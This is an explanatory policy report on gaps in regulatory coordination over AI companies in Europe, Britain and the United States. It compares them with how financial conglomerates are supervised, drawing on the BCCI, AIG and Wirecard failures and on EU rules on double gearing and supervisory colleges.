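The Court of Rome suspended the decision imposing the fine in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which calls the decision the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe. The court annulled it on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that the judgment rests almost entirely on a single procedural point.

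The court decided the case on jurisdiction. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, whose analysis PPC Land (2026) summarises, stress that it never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, including whether OpenAI should have notified the Garante of the March 2023 breach and whether it had a valid legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data. The outcome fits a 2019 EDPB opinion that the lead role can pass to another country's authority at any time before the first authority reaches a final decision.

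The case shows that an American company under investigation in one country can end that country's authority's power to decide by setting up a main establishment in another, even after the authority has done most of the work. Companies have ordinary business reasons for choosing Dublin, and OpenAI's move also gave Europeans an authority with clear responsibility for the company. But the new lead authority does not have to reach the same conclusions as the first or work at the same speed. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will normally give lead authorities 15 months to produce a draft decision in cross-border cases.

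The Chinese company DeepSeek had no lead authority, so the Garante could act without waiting for another regulator. When millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot in early 2025, the Garante immediately restricted the use of Italian users' data by the two companies that ran it (Garante Privacy, 2026). But its decision protected only people in Italy, and every other country had to decide for itself.

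### What a lead authority can achieve without a fine

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) often works by negotiation. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes five years of supervising AI in this way, with staff engaging with companies and making recommendations. Recently, for example, several companies had planned to train models on data that their AI agents extracted from email or private messaging services that users had connected. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, the DPC announced that the companies had committed not to do so.

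This action protected people before harm occurred, whereas a fine usually comes years later. Those protected include people who write to a user of such an agent without knowing that the agent reads their messages. However, the action provides incomplete accountability because the authority's statement does not name the companies or give the wording of their commitments. The authority promised to ensure that the companies keep these commitments and to take further action if necessary, but outsiders cannot check whether the companies comply.

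Under the AI Act, a company can also offer commitments to end a case. Once the AI Office accepts them, they are binding, and the company can be fined for breaking them. The AI Office must also publish its decision and name the company, so a company that wants to settle quietly would prefer the Irish method. The AI Office can use binding commitments only after it has opened proceedings, whereas the Irish authority can intervene while a product is still in preparation.

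### The duty to consult

The CJEU ruled on what an authority should do when its own case depends on a law that someone else enforces in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided in July 2023. Germany's competition authority had found that Meta abused its market power by combining data about Facebook users from different sources without valid consent. That finding relied on the GDPR, which the competition authority does not enforce, and Meta's lead data protection authority was in Ireland.

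The CJEU held that a competition authority may examine compliance with the GDPR if it needs to do so for its own case. But the EU treaties require authorities to cooperate sincerely, so it must follow a procedure:

1. It checks whether a data protection authority or the CJEU has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot depart from that ruling on the GDPR, but it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
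2. If the ruling's scope is unclear, if a data protection authority is examining the same conduct, or if nobody has examined it and the competition authority suspects a breach, it must consult the data protection authorities and ask for their cooperation.
3. The authority it consults must reply within a reasonable time. It can provide information, or say that it will start a case of its own with the other authorities.
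4. If it does not reply or does not object, the competition authority may continue.

In the Meta case, the German competition authority contacted the data protection authorities in Germany and Ireland. Those authorities were not investigating similar facts and raised no objection, so the court found no breach of the duty.

The procedure would matter for the nude-image example because the AI Act's new ban depends on whether the person shown gave "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent", wording that comes from data protection law. Suppose the example company claims that its app collects valid consent, and the Irish authority is already examining that claim, much as it is examining Grok's images. By the court's reasoning, the AI Office should ask the Irish authority before deciding whether the consent is valid, and it may have to wait for the Irish decision.

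The AI Office could describe the facts in its question because it would be using them to enforce the AI Act, but the Irish authority would have to gather its own evidence to use those facts against the company.

The judgment concerned a national competition authority, so extending it to the AI Office is an inference. The inference is strong because the duty of sincere cooperation comes from the EU treaties and applies to EU institutions too. The DMA High-Level Group's *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence* interprets the judgment as covering both national and EU authorities.

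The phrase "reasonable time" is a weakness for public safety. An authority that suspects a product is dangerous does not know how long it must wait, and the company can argue on appeal that the authority acted too soon.

### Guidelines and forums

The EDPB has applied the same principle to the DSA. In its final guidelines of September 2026, it states that data protection authorities, Digital Services Coordinators and the Commission should consult each other whenever one of them has to judge conduct under a law that another supervises. They should do so even where a country has given its data protection authority no formal role under the DSA. Public authorities had asked for practical help of this kind. The EDPB reports that the four that responded to its consultation concentrated on legal certainty, cooperation and the risk of conflicting enforcement. But the guidelines come from data protection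 authorities alone and cannot bind the Commission.

Authorities can consult each other quickly when they want to. On 16 April 2026, the Commission asked the EDPB to comment on the terms on which Alphabet would have to share search data with its rivals under the DMA. The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, replied on 5 May with non-binding advice. She warned that the proposed measures might not be enough to anonymise personal data in other circumstances, and urged the Commission to monitor how they work in practice.

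This was easier than a typical AI case would be because the Commission was setting future rules for one company, so it had no evidence against anyone to protect. It also helped that the Commission had already drafted joint guidelines with the EDPB on the DMA and the GDPR.

Cooperation with competition authorities is less settled. More than three years after the *Meta* judgment, the EDPB (2026) asked participants in a joint event with the Commission which exchanges between authorities would help most and under what conditions.

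For the AI Act and the GDPR, joint guidelines have been slow to arrive:

| Date | What officials expected |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Guidelines early in 2026, with a public consultation to follow |
| January 2026 | Guidelines "later this year" |
| March 2026 | A draft for consultation within months, without waiting for the AI Omnibus |
| June 2026 | A draft soon and perhaps a final version by the end of the year |

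The first date comes from the EU institutions' own data protection supervisor, the EDPS, quoted in *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year* (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025). The second comes from a joint opinion by the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Bertuzzi (2026) reported the March plan in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*, and Roccia (2026) reported the June one in *A view from Brussels*. No draft had appeared by early December, so a final version in 2026 is no longer realistic.

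The guidelines should cover transparency, risk assessment, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. Companies may learn that one document can serve as both the data protection impact assessment under the GDPR and the fundamental rights assessment that the AI Act will require of some deployers, which would remove duplicated work. Nothing officials have said publicly suggests that the guidelines will settle which regulator should lead when both laws cover the same harm.

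The DMA High-Level Group brings together EU networks of regulators for data protection, competition, consumer protection, telecommunications and media. In its paper on AI, the group identifies the same problem of inconsistent roles. The members count five laws that address manipulative design in AI interfaces and list the lack of consistent terminology among their most pressing issues. They suggest a shared definition of AI services "if appropriate".

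The group was set up under a law about open markets, and most of the examples in its paper concern competition and access to data. The paper hardly discusses physical danger or loss of control. The group has no power to decide cases. Its paper ends by proposing that the members continue the work and explore "possible mechanisms" of cooperation.

The AI Board, where the member states coordinate their enforcement of the AI Act, met for the tenth time on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Uuk reports that the states compared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices. The EDPS attends as an observer. The Board can advise the Commission on supervising a company, but unlike the EDPB, which can overrule a lead data protection authority, it cannot overrule the AI Office.

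### Borrowing another regime's tools

An authority that cannot easily enforce one law against a company directly may be able to use another. In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to either stop unlawfully transferring German users' data to China or withdraw its apps from German app stores. DeepSeek did not comply. The commissioner could have imposed a fine, but it would have been hard to collect from a company in China.

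On 27 June 2025, after informing Germany's Digital Services Coordinator, she instead reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content through the DSA's notice procedure. Anyone can submit such a notice. The companies must then examine it promptly and may lose their hosting exemption if they leave up clearly illegal content.

The notice was an inventive use of the DSA, but it was not an order. Apple and Google had to judge whether an app is illegal content because its operator breaches the GDPR, and lawyers can disagree about that. If the companies refused to act on the notice, the Berlin commissioner could not enforce the DSA against them, because that is the job of the Commission and the authorities in the countries where they are established.

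Financial supervisors have a more formal tool under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities can designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial sector. One of them then becomes the supplier's "lead overseer" and can request information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to provide information or admit inspectors risks a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

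The first list, from November 2025, contained 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, but no company that mainly develops models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. An overseer can therefore more easily see a bank's use of a model through Google's cloud than its use of one under a direct contract with a specialist developer.

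If the supervisors designated a specialist developer, they would examine whether banks could keep operating when its service failed or leaked data. They would have little reason to ask how the chatbot treats a user in despair. The overseer cannot order a supplier to follow its recommendations, although national supervisors can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

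### Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act or the AI Office. Existing regulators apply their own laws to AI companies, and four of them meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum: Ofcom, the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. The first three founded it in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined as a full member in 2021.

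The forum can plan joint work, publish shared research and help regulators notice that they are dealing with the same company. Its AI and Digital Hub, a pilot that began in 2024, gave innovators one informal answer from all four regulators to questions that fell within more than one regulator's remit. Ofcom and the ICO have agreed to identify companies of interest to both and share information about them where the law permits.

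The forum has no powers of its own, so it cannot open an investigation, compel a company to answer, decide which regulator should lead or settle a disagreement between its members. A House of Lords committee recommended in 2021 that Parliament give the forum a statutory basis, but it remains voluntary.

Its members therefore investigated Grok separately, each under its own law. The forum could have helped them avoid contradicting each other, but it could not have given Ofcom power over private exchanges with a chatbot. The forum also leaves out some relevant regulators. For example, a chatbot that offers to treat depression may be a medical device, but the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which would decide whether it is, is not a member.

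### The United States: several authorities and no lead

American AI companies answer to state and federal authorities that have no common procedure. California, New York and Illinois each have their own frontier AI law and can enforce only that law. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

California's legislators included two provisions for coordination. The state may share incident reports with the federal government and other state agencies. Its Office of Emergency Services may also accept a report made under a federal rule in place of one to California, if the federal standard is at least as strict. The second provision will have little effect until the federal government adopts such a rule.

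The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comes closest to having a national view of these companies. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had demanded documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had also sought testimony from Anthropic's executives and had said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. In the EU, the AI Office and the Irish Data Protection Commission would have to collect documents like those the FTC demanded separately, under the limits on reuse described above.

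The FTC's authority comes from a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which is broad enough to cover a chatbot that harms users, a misleading safety claim or careless use of data. But no rule specifies beforehand which safeguards a model needs, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. Instead, it obtains an order, often by settlement, and can seek penalties if the company later violates that order.

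The White House has added voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

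The accord does not create a supervisor, and missing one of its deadlines breaks no law. The FTC might still be able to enforce some of it indirectly, because a company that falsely tells the public that independent auditors check its safety controls could be engaging in a deceptive practice. The FTC could not use this approach against a company that withdrew from the accord and stopped making such statements.

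## How financial conglomerates are supervised, and the failures behind the rules

Financial supervisors dealt with groups that answer to many authorities long before AI regulators did. Each licensed company in a financial group has its own supervisor, which checks the company's managers and its capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses). Under consolidated supervision, one authority also examines the parent and its subsidiaries as if they were a single firm. A financial conglomerate has significant business in insurance and also in banking or investment services. It needs a further layer of supervision because banking supervisors usually have no authority over insurers, nor insurance supervisors over banks.

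Large groups collapsed in 1991, 2008 and 2020 even though each included licensed companies under supervision. In each case, the group's legal form or label meant that nobody had an effective view of the whole group.

### BCCI: a bank without a supervisor for the whole group

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had a holding company in Luxembourg and two main banks, one in Luxembourg and one in the Cayman Islands. Its managers ran much of the business from London. Luxembourg's banking supervision did not cover the holding company because it was not legally a bank, and nearly all of the group's business took place outside Luxembourg. The Bank of England supervised the British branches but relied heavily on Luxembourg for the rest. Until 1987 different accounting firms audited the two banks, so no auditor saw both sets of books.

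In the late 1980s, supervisors from several countries formed a group, known as a college, to exchange information about BCCI, but none of them was responsible for the whole bank. In 1990 BCCI pleaded guilty in a money laundering case in Tampa, Florida. Authorities closed the bank in July 1991, after its auditors reported fraud on a very large scale. According to the Bank of England, British depositors waited more than nine months for compensation because a court did not order the winding-up until January 1992. Payments began that April.

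The British government and the Bank of England asked a senior judge, Lord Justice Bingham, to investigate. The government published his report in full except for the supporting appendices, according to Hansard (1992), the record of parliamentary debates. Among other questions, Bingham considered whether the Bank could have revoked BCCI's licence after the Tampa case, according to The Independent's list of findings. In a later debate, the government acknowledged that the report made "significant criticisms" of the Bank's supervision (Hansard, 1992). The Independent's *Untouchables at the Bank of England* went further and called the report a "devastating indictment" of 19 years of failings. Bingham himself was more cautious, saying "It is not a story which lends itself to simple categorical judgements".

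The Bank of England reported that learning from BCCI's collapse was a major priority in 1992 for its own staff and for international committees of supervisors. That year the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banking supervision, called for every international bank to have a home authority capable of supervising the whole group. A 1995 EU law, often called the post-BCCI directive, required authorities to refuse a licence if a firm's close links with other companies would prevent effective supervision.

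### AIG: a trillion-dollar group under a savings bank regulator

American International Group (AIG) was the world's largest insurance organisation before the 2008 financial crisis, with more than $1 trillion in assets. It also owned a small savings bank, which opened in 2000. American law at the time placed the parent companies of savings banks, or "thrifts", under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), so the OTS became the consolidated supervisor of all of AIG. The savings bank had $1.1 billion in assets, about a thousandth of the group's, according to *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (Finn, 2010), testimony by an OTS regional director.

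American states and foreign authorities supervised AIG's insurance companies. The losses that brought the group down came mainly from a subsidiary called AIG Financial Products, which had no such supervisor. It sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller receives regular fees and promises to pay if a loan or bond defaults. The swaps resemble insurance, but a 2000 law had exempted them from regulation by the federal securities and commodities authorities, and state insurance supervisors could not regulate them. AIG guaranteed all the subsidiary's obligations, so customers relied on the parent's excellent credit rating.

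The Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010) reports that the subsidiary's operating income grew from $131 million in 1994 to $949 million in 2006. In 2007 it lost $11.5 billion, twice its total net income over the previous 13 years. Only 125 of its roughly 44,000 contracts drove these losses. They covered complex securities, many of them backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit).

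AIG's models estimated that the insured securities had almost no chance of defaulting. As late as August 2007, the head of the subsidiary told investors that it was hard to imagine "losing $1 in any of those transactions". But many of the contracts required AIG to hand over cash as security (collateral) when the market price of the insured securities or AIG's own credit rating fell. AIG could therefore run out of cash before anything defaulted, and it did. The first loss from an actual default, $15 million, came only in the last quarter of 2008, after the rescue.

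The timeline below combines accounts from the Congressional Oversight Panel, Finn, and *September 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official report on the causes of the crisis.

| Date | At AIG | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | Financial Products decides to stop selling protection on subprime securities, but keeps about $80 billion of obligations and commitments | In March 2006 the OTS tells AIG's board of weak risk controls at the subsidiary |
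| January 2007 | The subsidiary has just ended a year with operating income of $949 million | France's banking authority accepts OTS supervision as equivalent to the EU's |
| Summer 2007 | Customers begin to demand collateral | The OTS judges the risk in the swaps too small to measure and postpones a fuller review |
| February 2008 | AIG announces $11.1 billion of losses on the swaps for the last quarter of 2007 | In March the OTS lowers its rating of AIG |
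| 16 September 2008 | The Federal Reserve Bank of New York agrees to lend AIG $85 billion | The OTS restricts dealings between the savings bank and the rest of the group |

The OTS began its in-depth review of the swaps only in September 2008 and completed it more than a month after the rescue. Government aid reached $182 billion. AIG repaid the Federal Reserve's loans, and the support ended in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*.

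### Why Europe accepted AIG's American supervisor

The EU's Financial Conglomerates Directive requires European authorities to check whether a group with a parent outside the EU already has equivalent supervision at home. In January 2007, France's Commission Bancaire, which coordinated the supervision of AIG's European business, decided that the OTS's supervision was equivalent. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, European supervisors therefore did not examine Financial Products, although it was based in London, except where its activities affected Banque AIG, a French subsidiary.

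Finn stressed that the decision gave the OTS no additional powers. European authorities had therefore stepped back in reliance on an American agency whose powers had not changed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission was less sympathetic, finding that the OTS had actively sought this status and had assured Europeans that it would continuously review AIG and its subsidiaries on site. John Reich, a former director of the OTS, compared the OTS supervising AIG to "a gnat on an elephant" and told the commission that he had not understood his agency's responsibilities under the directive.

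### What the inquiries concluded about AIG

Finn defended the OTS by arguing that its legal powers were designed to protect the savings bank and its depositors. By that standard, the agency did its job, because it sealed off the savings bank in time. The Congressional Oversight Panel replied that the OTS had both the power and the duty to spot AIG's risks and make the company reduce them. The commission concluded that AIG had deliberately chosen a weak federal regulator that lacked the capability to supervise a group of AIG's size.

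The evidence favours the critics on the narrow question of whether the OTS could examine Financial Products, since it did so from 2004 onwards and made recommendations to AIG's board. But its examinations started from concern for the safety of a very small bank, so a subsidiary that had no dealings with that bank was unlikely to seem urgent. It is less certain that a stronger supervisor would have prevented the collapse. The panel itself thought it unlikely, because AIG's own managers did not understand the risk.

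Some of AIG's troubles began inside its well-supervised life insurance companies, so gaps in regulation do not explain all of them. These companies lent out securities for cash that borrowers could reclaim at short notice, and AIG invested much of it in mortgage-backed securities. The Texas insurance regulator discovered this in mid-2007. At a college of AIG's supervisors that November, it told the OTS about the practice and about $1 billion in unrealised losses, and it later raised the matter again privately. According to the panel, the OTS did not follow up.

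The state regulators worked with AIG to shrink the lending programme gradually, from $76 billion to $58 billion by September 2008. Then the crisis at Financial Products frightened the borrowers, who demanded about $24 billion back between 12 and 30 September. The two problems made each other worse. The insurance companies still had assets, but their regulators restricted the flow of cash to the parent to protect policyholders. The group ran out of money even though each supervisor could defend its own decisions.

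Congress abolished the OTS in its post-crisis reforms. *AIG Remains in TARP* (2012), a report by the rescue programme's inspector general (SIGTARP), notes that OTS officials had admitted failures in regulating AIG.

### Wirecard: a technology company that owned a bank

Wirecard processed electronic payments for shops and websites and owned a licensed bank. It belonged to Germany's DAX 30 index of leading companies and described itself as a global technology group, according to *Fast Track Peer Review on the Wirecard case* (2020), a question-and-answer page from ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority. In June 2020, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion recorded in its accounts probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency a few days later.

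BaFin, the German financial supervisor, supervised Wirecard Bank. Its duty to supervise the whole group depended on whether the parent, Wirecard AG, was a "financial holding company". Enria (2020), then the European Central Bank's (ECB's) chief banking supervisor, explained in a letter to a member of the German parliament that, to qualify, the parent's subsidiaries had to be "exclusively or mainly" banks or other financial institutions. "Mainly" meant that these institutions accounted for more than half of the group's equity, assets, revenues, staff or another indicator that the supervisor considered relevant.

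In 2017, BaFin classified Wirecard AG, the group's parent company, as a technology company. According to the law firm CBH, BaFin therefore dealt with the parent only as a listed company. It left the first check of Wirecard's accounts to a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), and considered a regional government in Bavaria responsible for other supervision of the parent.

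Official accounts differ on the ECB's part in this. CBH quotes a German parliamentary paper that describes BaFin's classification as in line with a later statement by the ECB. Enria wrote that the ECB had played no role in assessing whether Wirecard was a financial holding company, but he confirmed that an ECB decision of January 2019 on a planned reorganisation of the group had cited BaFin's classification as a fact. Perhaps both accounts refer to this decision. If so, the ECB had relied on the classification without checking it, and citing it then looked like confirmation.

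At the European Commission's request, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed how the German authorities BaFin and FREP had supervised Wirecard's financial reporting. The review was published as *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020). The deficiencies ESMA announced included strict confidentiality rules, which may have hindered BaFin and FREP from exchanging relevant information. EU Reporter's *ESMA identifies deficiencies in German supervision of Wirecard financial reporting* (2020) also lists poor coordination between teams inside BaFin. *What are the wider supervisory implications of the Wirecard case* (2020), a study for the European Parliament, includes "Know the business model" among its lessons for supervisors.

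Germany then abolished the two-stage system and gave BaFin full responsibility for checking listed companies' accounts. ESMA assessed the reforms in its *Follow-up Report to the fast-track peer review* (2024), and the trade publication Vixio describes ESMA as broadly satisfied in *EU Financial Supervisor Satisfied With Germany's Post-Wirecard Progress*. In 2024 the EU wrote the 50 percent test into its banking regulation, so that a single indicator above half can be enough to meet it.

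Classifying Wirecard differently might not have exposed the fraud, because consolidated supervision checks capital and risk controls, and a supervisor that trusted the company's audited accounts would have started from false figures. But it would have given BaFin a reason, and stronger powers, to ask where the group's money was.

### The Joint Forum's principles

As banks, insurers and securities firms merged into larger groups in the 1990s, their supervisors began to work together across sectors. In a 1995 report they identified the main dangers, including capital counted more than once, losses spreading between companies, conflicts of interest and group structures that outsiders could not understand. *Big tech regulation* (Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues, 2022), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, traces how this work developed.

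The supervisors' committee became the Joint Forum, which issued its first principles in 1999. They covered measuring a group's capital, sharing information between supervisors, assessing the suitability of managers and major shareholders, and controlling concentrated risks and dealings inside the group. After the financial crisis, the Joint Forum revised them to close regulatory gaps and remove supervisors' blind spots. The 2012 version has 21 principles.

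The principles have no legal force of their own, but they set a demanding standard. *Risk-Based Supervision of Cross Border Groups* (2021), a guide from the Toronto Centre, which trains supervisors, explains that authorities should have access to a group's unregulated companies. They should also refuse to authorise a structure so opaque that they cannot tell what business it does, who manages it and whether it has enough capital.

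The Joint Forum's principles expressly left out groups that combine commercial business with only one regulated financial sector. Wirecard owned a bank but no insurer, so neither these principles nor the EU rules on conglomerates would have covered it, even if BaFin had classified it differently. Only the banking rules on financial holding companies could have brought the whole group under supervision.

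### Which groups the EU directive covers

The Financial Conglomerates Directive of 2002 turned much of the Joint Forum's approach into EU law. It adds "supplementary supervision" of the group to the separate supervision of each licensed company. The group must include at least one insurer and at least one bank or investment firm, and it must pass tests of size:

- If the company at the top is not itself a regulated financial firm, financial business must make up more than 40 percent of the group's balance sheet.
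- Both the insurance side and the banking and investment side must be significant, which normally means more than 10 percent of the group's financial business. This figure is the average of the sector's share of financial assets and its share of capital requirements.
- Even below 10 percent, the directive presumes that the smaller sector is significant if its balance sheet exceeds €6 billion, although authorities can agree to exempt such a group.

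Suppose an unregulated holding company directly owns a bank with €60 billion in assets, an insurer with €8 billion and a retail chain with €32 billion. Financial business makes up 68 percent of the group's assets. The insurer has about 12 percent of the financial assets. If it also has 10 percent of the capital requirements, the two shares average about 11 percent, so the group is a financial conglomerate.

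Suppose that the retail chain grows to €132 billion and nothing else changes. Financial business falls to 34 percent of the group, so the group is no longer a conglomerate under the directive. The bank and the insurer are as large as before, and a loss in one could still damage the other. Their own supervisors still oversee them, but the extra group supervision ends.

In the speech *Stronger together, separately strong*, ECB Supervisory Board member Montagner (2025) calls the thresholds necessary but not sufficient. When a bank seeks the more favourable capital treatment available to conglomerates, the ECB also examines whether the group actually manages its risks centrally.

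### The coordinator and the exchange of information

The directive requires each conglomerate's supervisors to have a single coordinator and specifies which authority it should be. If a regulated firm heads the group, the coordinator is that firm's supervisor. If an unregulated holding company heads it, the coordinator is usually the supervisor of a regulated subsidiary in the holding company's country. If both a bank and an insurer are based there, the supervisor of the larger sector is the coordinator.

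For example, a holding company in Frankfurt that owns a large German bank, a smaller German insurer and a French insurer would usually have the bank's supervisor as its coordinator. The authorities can agree on a different one if the normal result would be inappropriate. They must hear the group's opinion first, but the group cannot choose the coordinator itself.

The coordinator gathers and distributes information, assesses the group's finances, checks its capital, concentrated risks and internal dealings, and plans joint supervisory work. The other authorities keep their powers, so if the coordinator finds a problem in the insurer, it informs the insurance supervisor, which decides what to order. The coordinator can act directly against the holding company. According to Montagner, the ECB coordinated supervision of 29 conglomerates in 2024, and national authorities remain fully responsible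 for supervising insurers.

Authorities must share information essential to another authority's work on their own initiative, and relevant information on request. The directive lists the subjects that this exchange must cover at a minimum, including the group's structure, financial situation, major shareholders and risk management, and adverse developments that could seriously affect its companies. Before an authority imposes a major penalty or approves an important change in ownership or management, it must consult the others if the decision matters to their work. In an emergency, it may act first and inform them afterwards.

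Professional secrecy still protects the information after it is shared, because the receiving authority must also keep it confidential. A legal duty of this kind would have helped with the obstacles ESMA found in Germany. It would have helped less with AIG, where the Texas regulator did share its concerns and the OTS failed to act on them.

### Capital that counts twice

A group can look safe to every supervisor of its individual companies and still have too little capital. Suppose a bank has capital of 100 and needs 80. It invests 60 in an insurer that needs capital of 60.

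| | Capital | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank alone | 100 | 80 | 20 to spare |
| Insurer alone | 60 | 60 | Exactly enough |
| Group | 100 | 140 | 40 short |

The insurer's 60 of capital came from the bank, so outside investors have provided only 100 to cover risks that require 140. Supervisors call this double gearing.

The group calculation removes the internal investment before comparing capital with requirements. Subtracting the 60 from the bank's capital gives the same shortfall of 40, because it leaves the bank with 40 against a requirement of 80. To close the gap, the group has to raise 40 from outside or reduce its risks.

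If the insurer loses 30, it is left with half the capital it needs. The bank's investment in the insurer also falls by 30, which cuts the bank's capital from 100 to 70, below its own requirement. Both companies are now in breach, and the bank cannot rescue the insurer without weakening itself further.

The EU allows an exception in the bank's own calculation, known as the Danish Compromise because governments agreed to it under a Danish presidency of the Council. With its supervisor's permission, a bank in a conglomerate may treat its stake in an insurer as a risky investment instead of subtracting the whole amount from its capital. If the rules required capital equal to a tenth of the stake, the bank in the example would need 86 and would pass with 100. The conglomerate calculation still excludes the double counting, so the group as a whole would fail.

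Banks value the exception because it makes owning an insurer much cheaper. Montagner accepted it where strong insurance regulation protects the capital, but warned that it was "not a blank cheque". The ECB also expects insurers to hold enough capital without relying on extraordinary help from their parent companies.

### Dealings inside the group and concentrated risk

Companies in the same group lend to each other, guarantee each other's debts and sell each other assets. These dealings can be efficient, but they can also move money out of an insurer to support a struggling bank, at the expense of policyholders. The directive requires a conglomerate to report significant internal dealings at least once a year. If no other threshold is set, a transaction counts as significant when it exceeds 5 percent of the group's total capital requirement.

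Member states may also set limits. The ECB expects companies in a group to deal with each other on the terms they would offer an unrelated company. In its 2024 guide for the conglomerates it coordinates, it asks them to report and explain any single exposure within the group above 25 percent of the group's own capital.

Supervisors use the reports on concentrated risk to find exposures that add up across a group. Suppose a group's bank has lent 30 to a property developer and its insurer holds bonds worth 25 from the same developer. Each amount may be within that company's limits, but the group would lose up to 55 if the developer failed. AIG had this kind of concentration, because both its swaps and its insurers' lending programme depended on the American mortgage market.

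Legal separation between companies gives less protection than it seems to. The Toronto Centre describes a bank that had transferred loans to a separate company, which financed them by selling bonds to investors. When too many borrowers failed to repay, the bank supported the company to protect its reputation, although it had no legal obligation to do so. This weakened the bank so much that its parent had to put in more capital. A supervisor could not have predicted this support from the contracts alone.

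### Supervisory colleges

A conglomerate with companies in many countries has too many supervisors for one coordinator to consult informally. The supervisors meet in a group called a college, usually led by the conglomerate's home supervisor, to compare assessments, agree on priorities and plan joint inspections. For European conglomerates led by large banks, the ECB chairs the college and sets the agenda for joint reviews.

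According to the Toronto Centre, even occasional phone calls between supervisors are far better than no contact, but some supervisors do not make even those. Its guide also says that members of supervisory colleges often cooperate under memoranda of understanding, which have no legal force. Each decision remains with a national authority rather than the college, except under unusual arrangements such as the ECB's.

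The size of a college is also a difficulty, because one that includes every supervisor concerned may be too large to work well, while a small core group leaves others uninformed. In the Toronto Centre's example, a securities company operates in 25 countries, and its subsidiary in one of them earns 3 percent of the group's income. The home supervisor has little reason to spend time on that subsidiary. Yet the subsidiary is one of only two securities firms in its country, where the government relies on such firms to increase saving for retirement. The local supervisor may see careless checks against money laundering that point to a problem throughout the group, and the Toronto Centre advises that supervisor to raise the concern before the college meets.

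In a second example, a group has a bank and a securities firm in each of two countries, and one of the securities firms owns a finance company that nobody supervises. The lead supervisor has friendly but irregular contact with two of its counterparts. The third refuses to talk to banking supervisors, citing differences in accounting rules. Without that authority's help, the lead supervisor cannot tell whether the finance company has borrowed heavily from the rest of the group. The guide recommends patient persuasion and, if that fails, questioning the group's management directly, but the authority and the managers may prefer not to cooperate.

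### How well the arrangements work

The clearest benefit of the European rules is that supervisors who apply the group calculation will find capital that two companies have both counted, which they might otherwise miss. It is much harder to show that the rules prevent failures, because a crisis that coordination averted leaves little evidence.

Large bank-insurance groups have failed under the directive. Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch group, collapsed in the autumn of 2008. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to a joint rescue, but less than a week later the Dutch state bought the Dutch businesses separately. The Netherlands also nationalised the bank-insurer SNS Reaal in 2013 after heavy losses on property loans. These cases suggest that supervisors who coordinate in normal times may still put national interests first when governments have to pay. They do not prove that supplementary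 supervision is useless, because it was never meant to replace good supervision of each bank.

Ehrentraud and colleagues point to limits in the rules themselves. The directive focuses on capital, concentrated risk and transactions, and has no specific provisions on companies that share data or computer systems. If a conglomerate belongs to a wider commercial group, supplementary supervision does not cover the group's other companies. American rules for bank owners apply only if the group controls a bank. China goes further and requires companies with large holdings in at least two kinds of financial firm to place them under a supervised holding company. Its rules cover dependencies within that financial part of the group, but not those between it and the rest of the group.

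These limits matter most for technology companies that offer payments or loans alongside a much larger business. The paper considers two remedies, segregation and inclusion. Segregation would place all financial activities in a separate subgroup and restrict its links with the rest of the group. This is simpler to supervise, but it could remove the advantage of combining the services, and the separation might not hold in a crisis. Inclusion would give the parent duties for the whole group, mainly on governance, conduct and the reliability of its systems. Capital rules would apply to the group only where appropriate.

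The paper describes inclusion as better suited to such companies, but more complex and potentially too burdensome for a group with only a small financial business. It also predicts that companies would arrange their affairs to stay below any single threshold. It therefore proposes several thresholds, any one of which would bring a group under the rules, and would let supervisors consider other measures of the group's importance.

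## Which lessons from finance carry over to AI firms

Supervisors of financial conglomerates add up capital across a group. They also examine the whole group together, with one authority coordinating while the others share information and meet in a college. The capital calculation is hard to copy for AI firms, which have nothing equivalent to capital. The working arrangements are easier to copy, and the EU already has several of them within individual laws but mostly lacks them across different laws.

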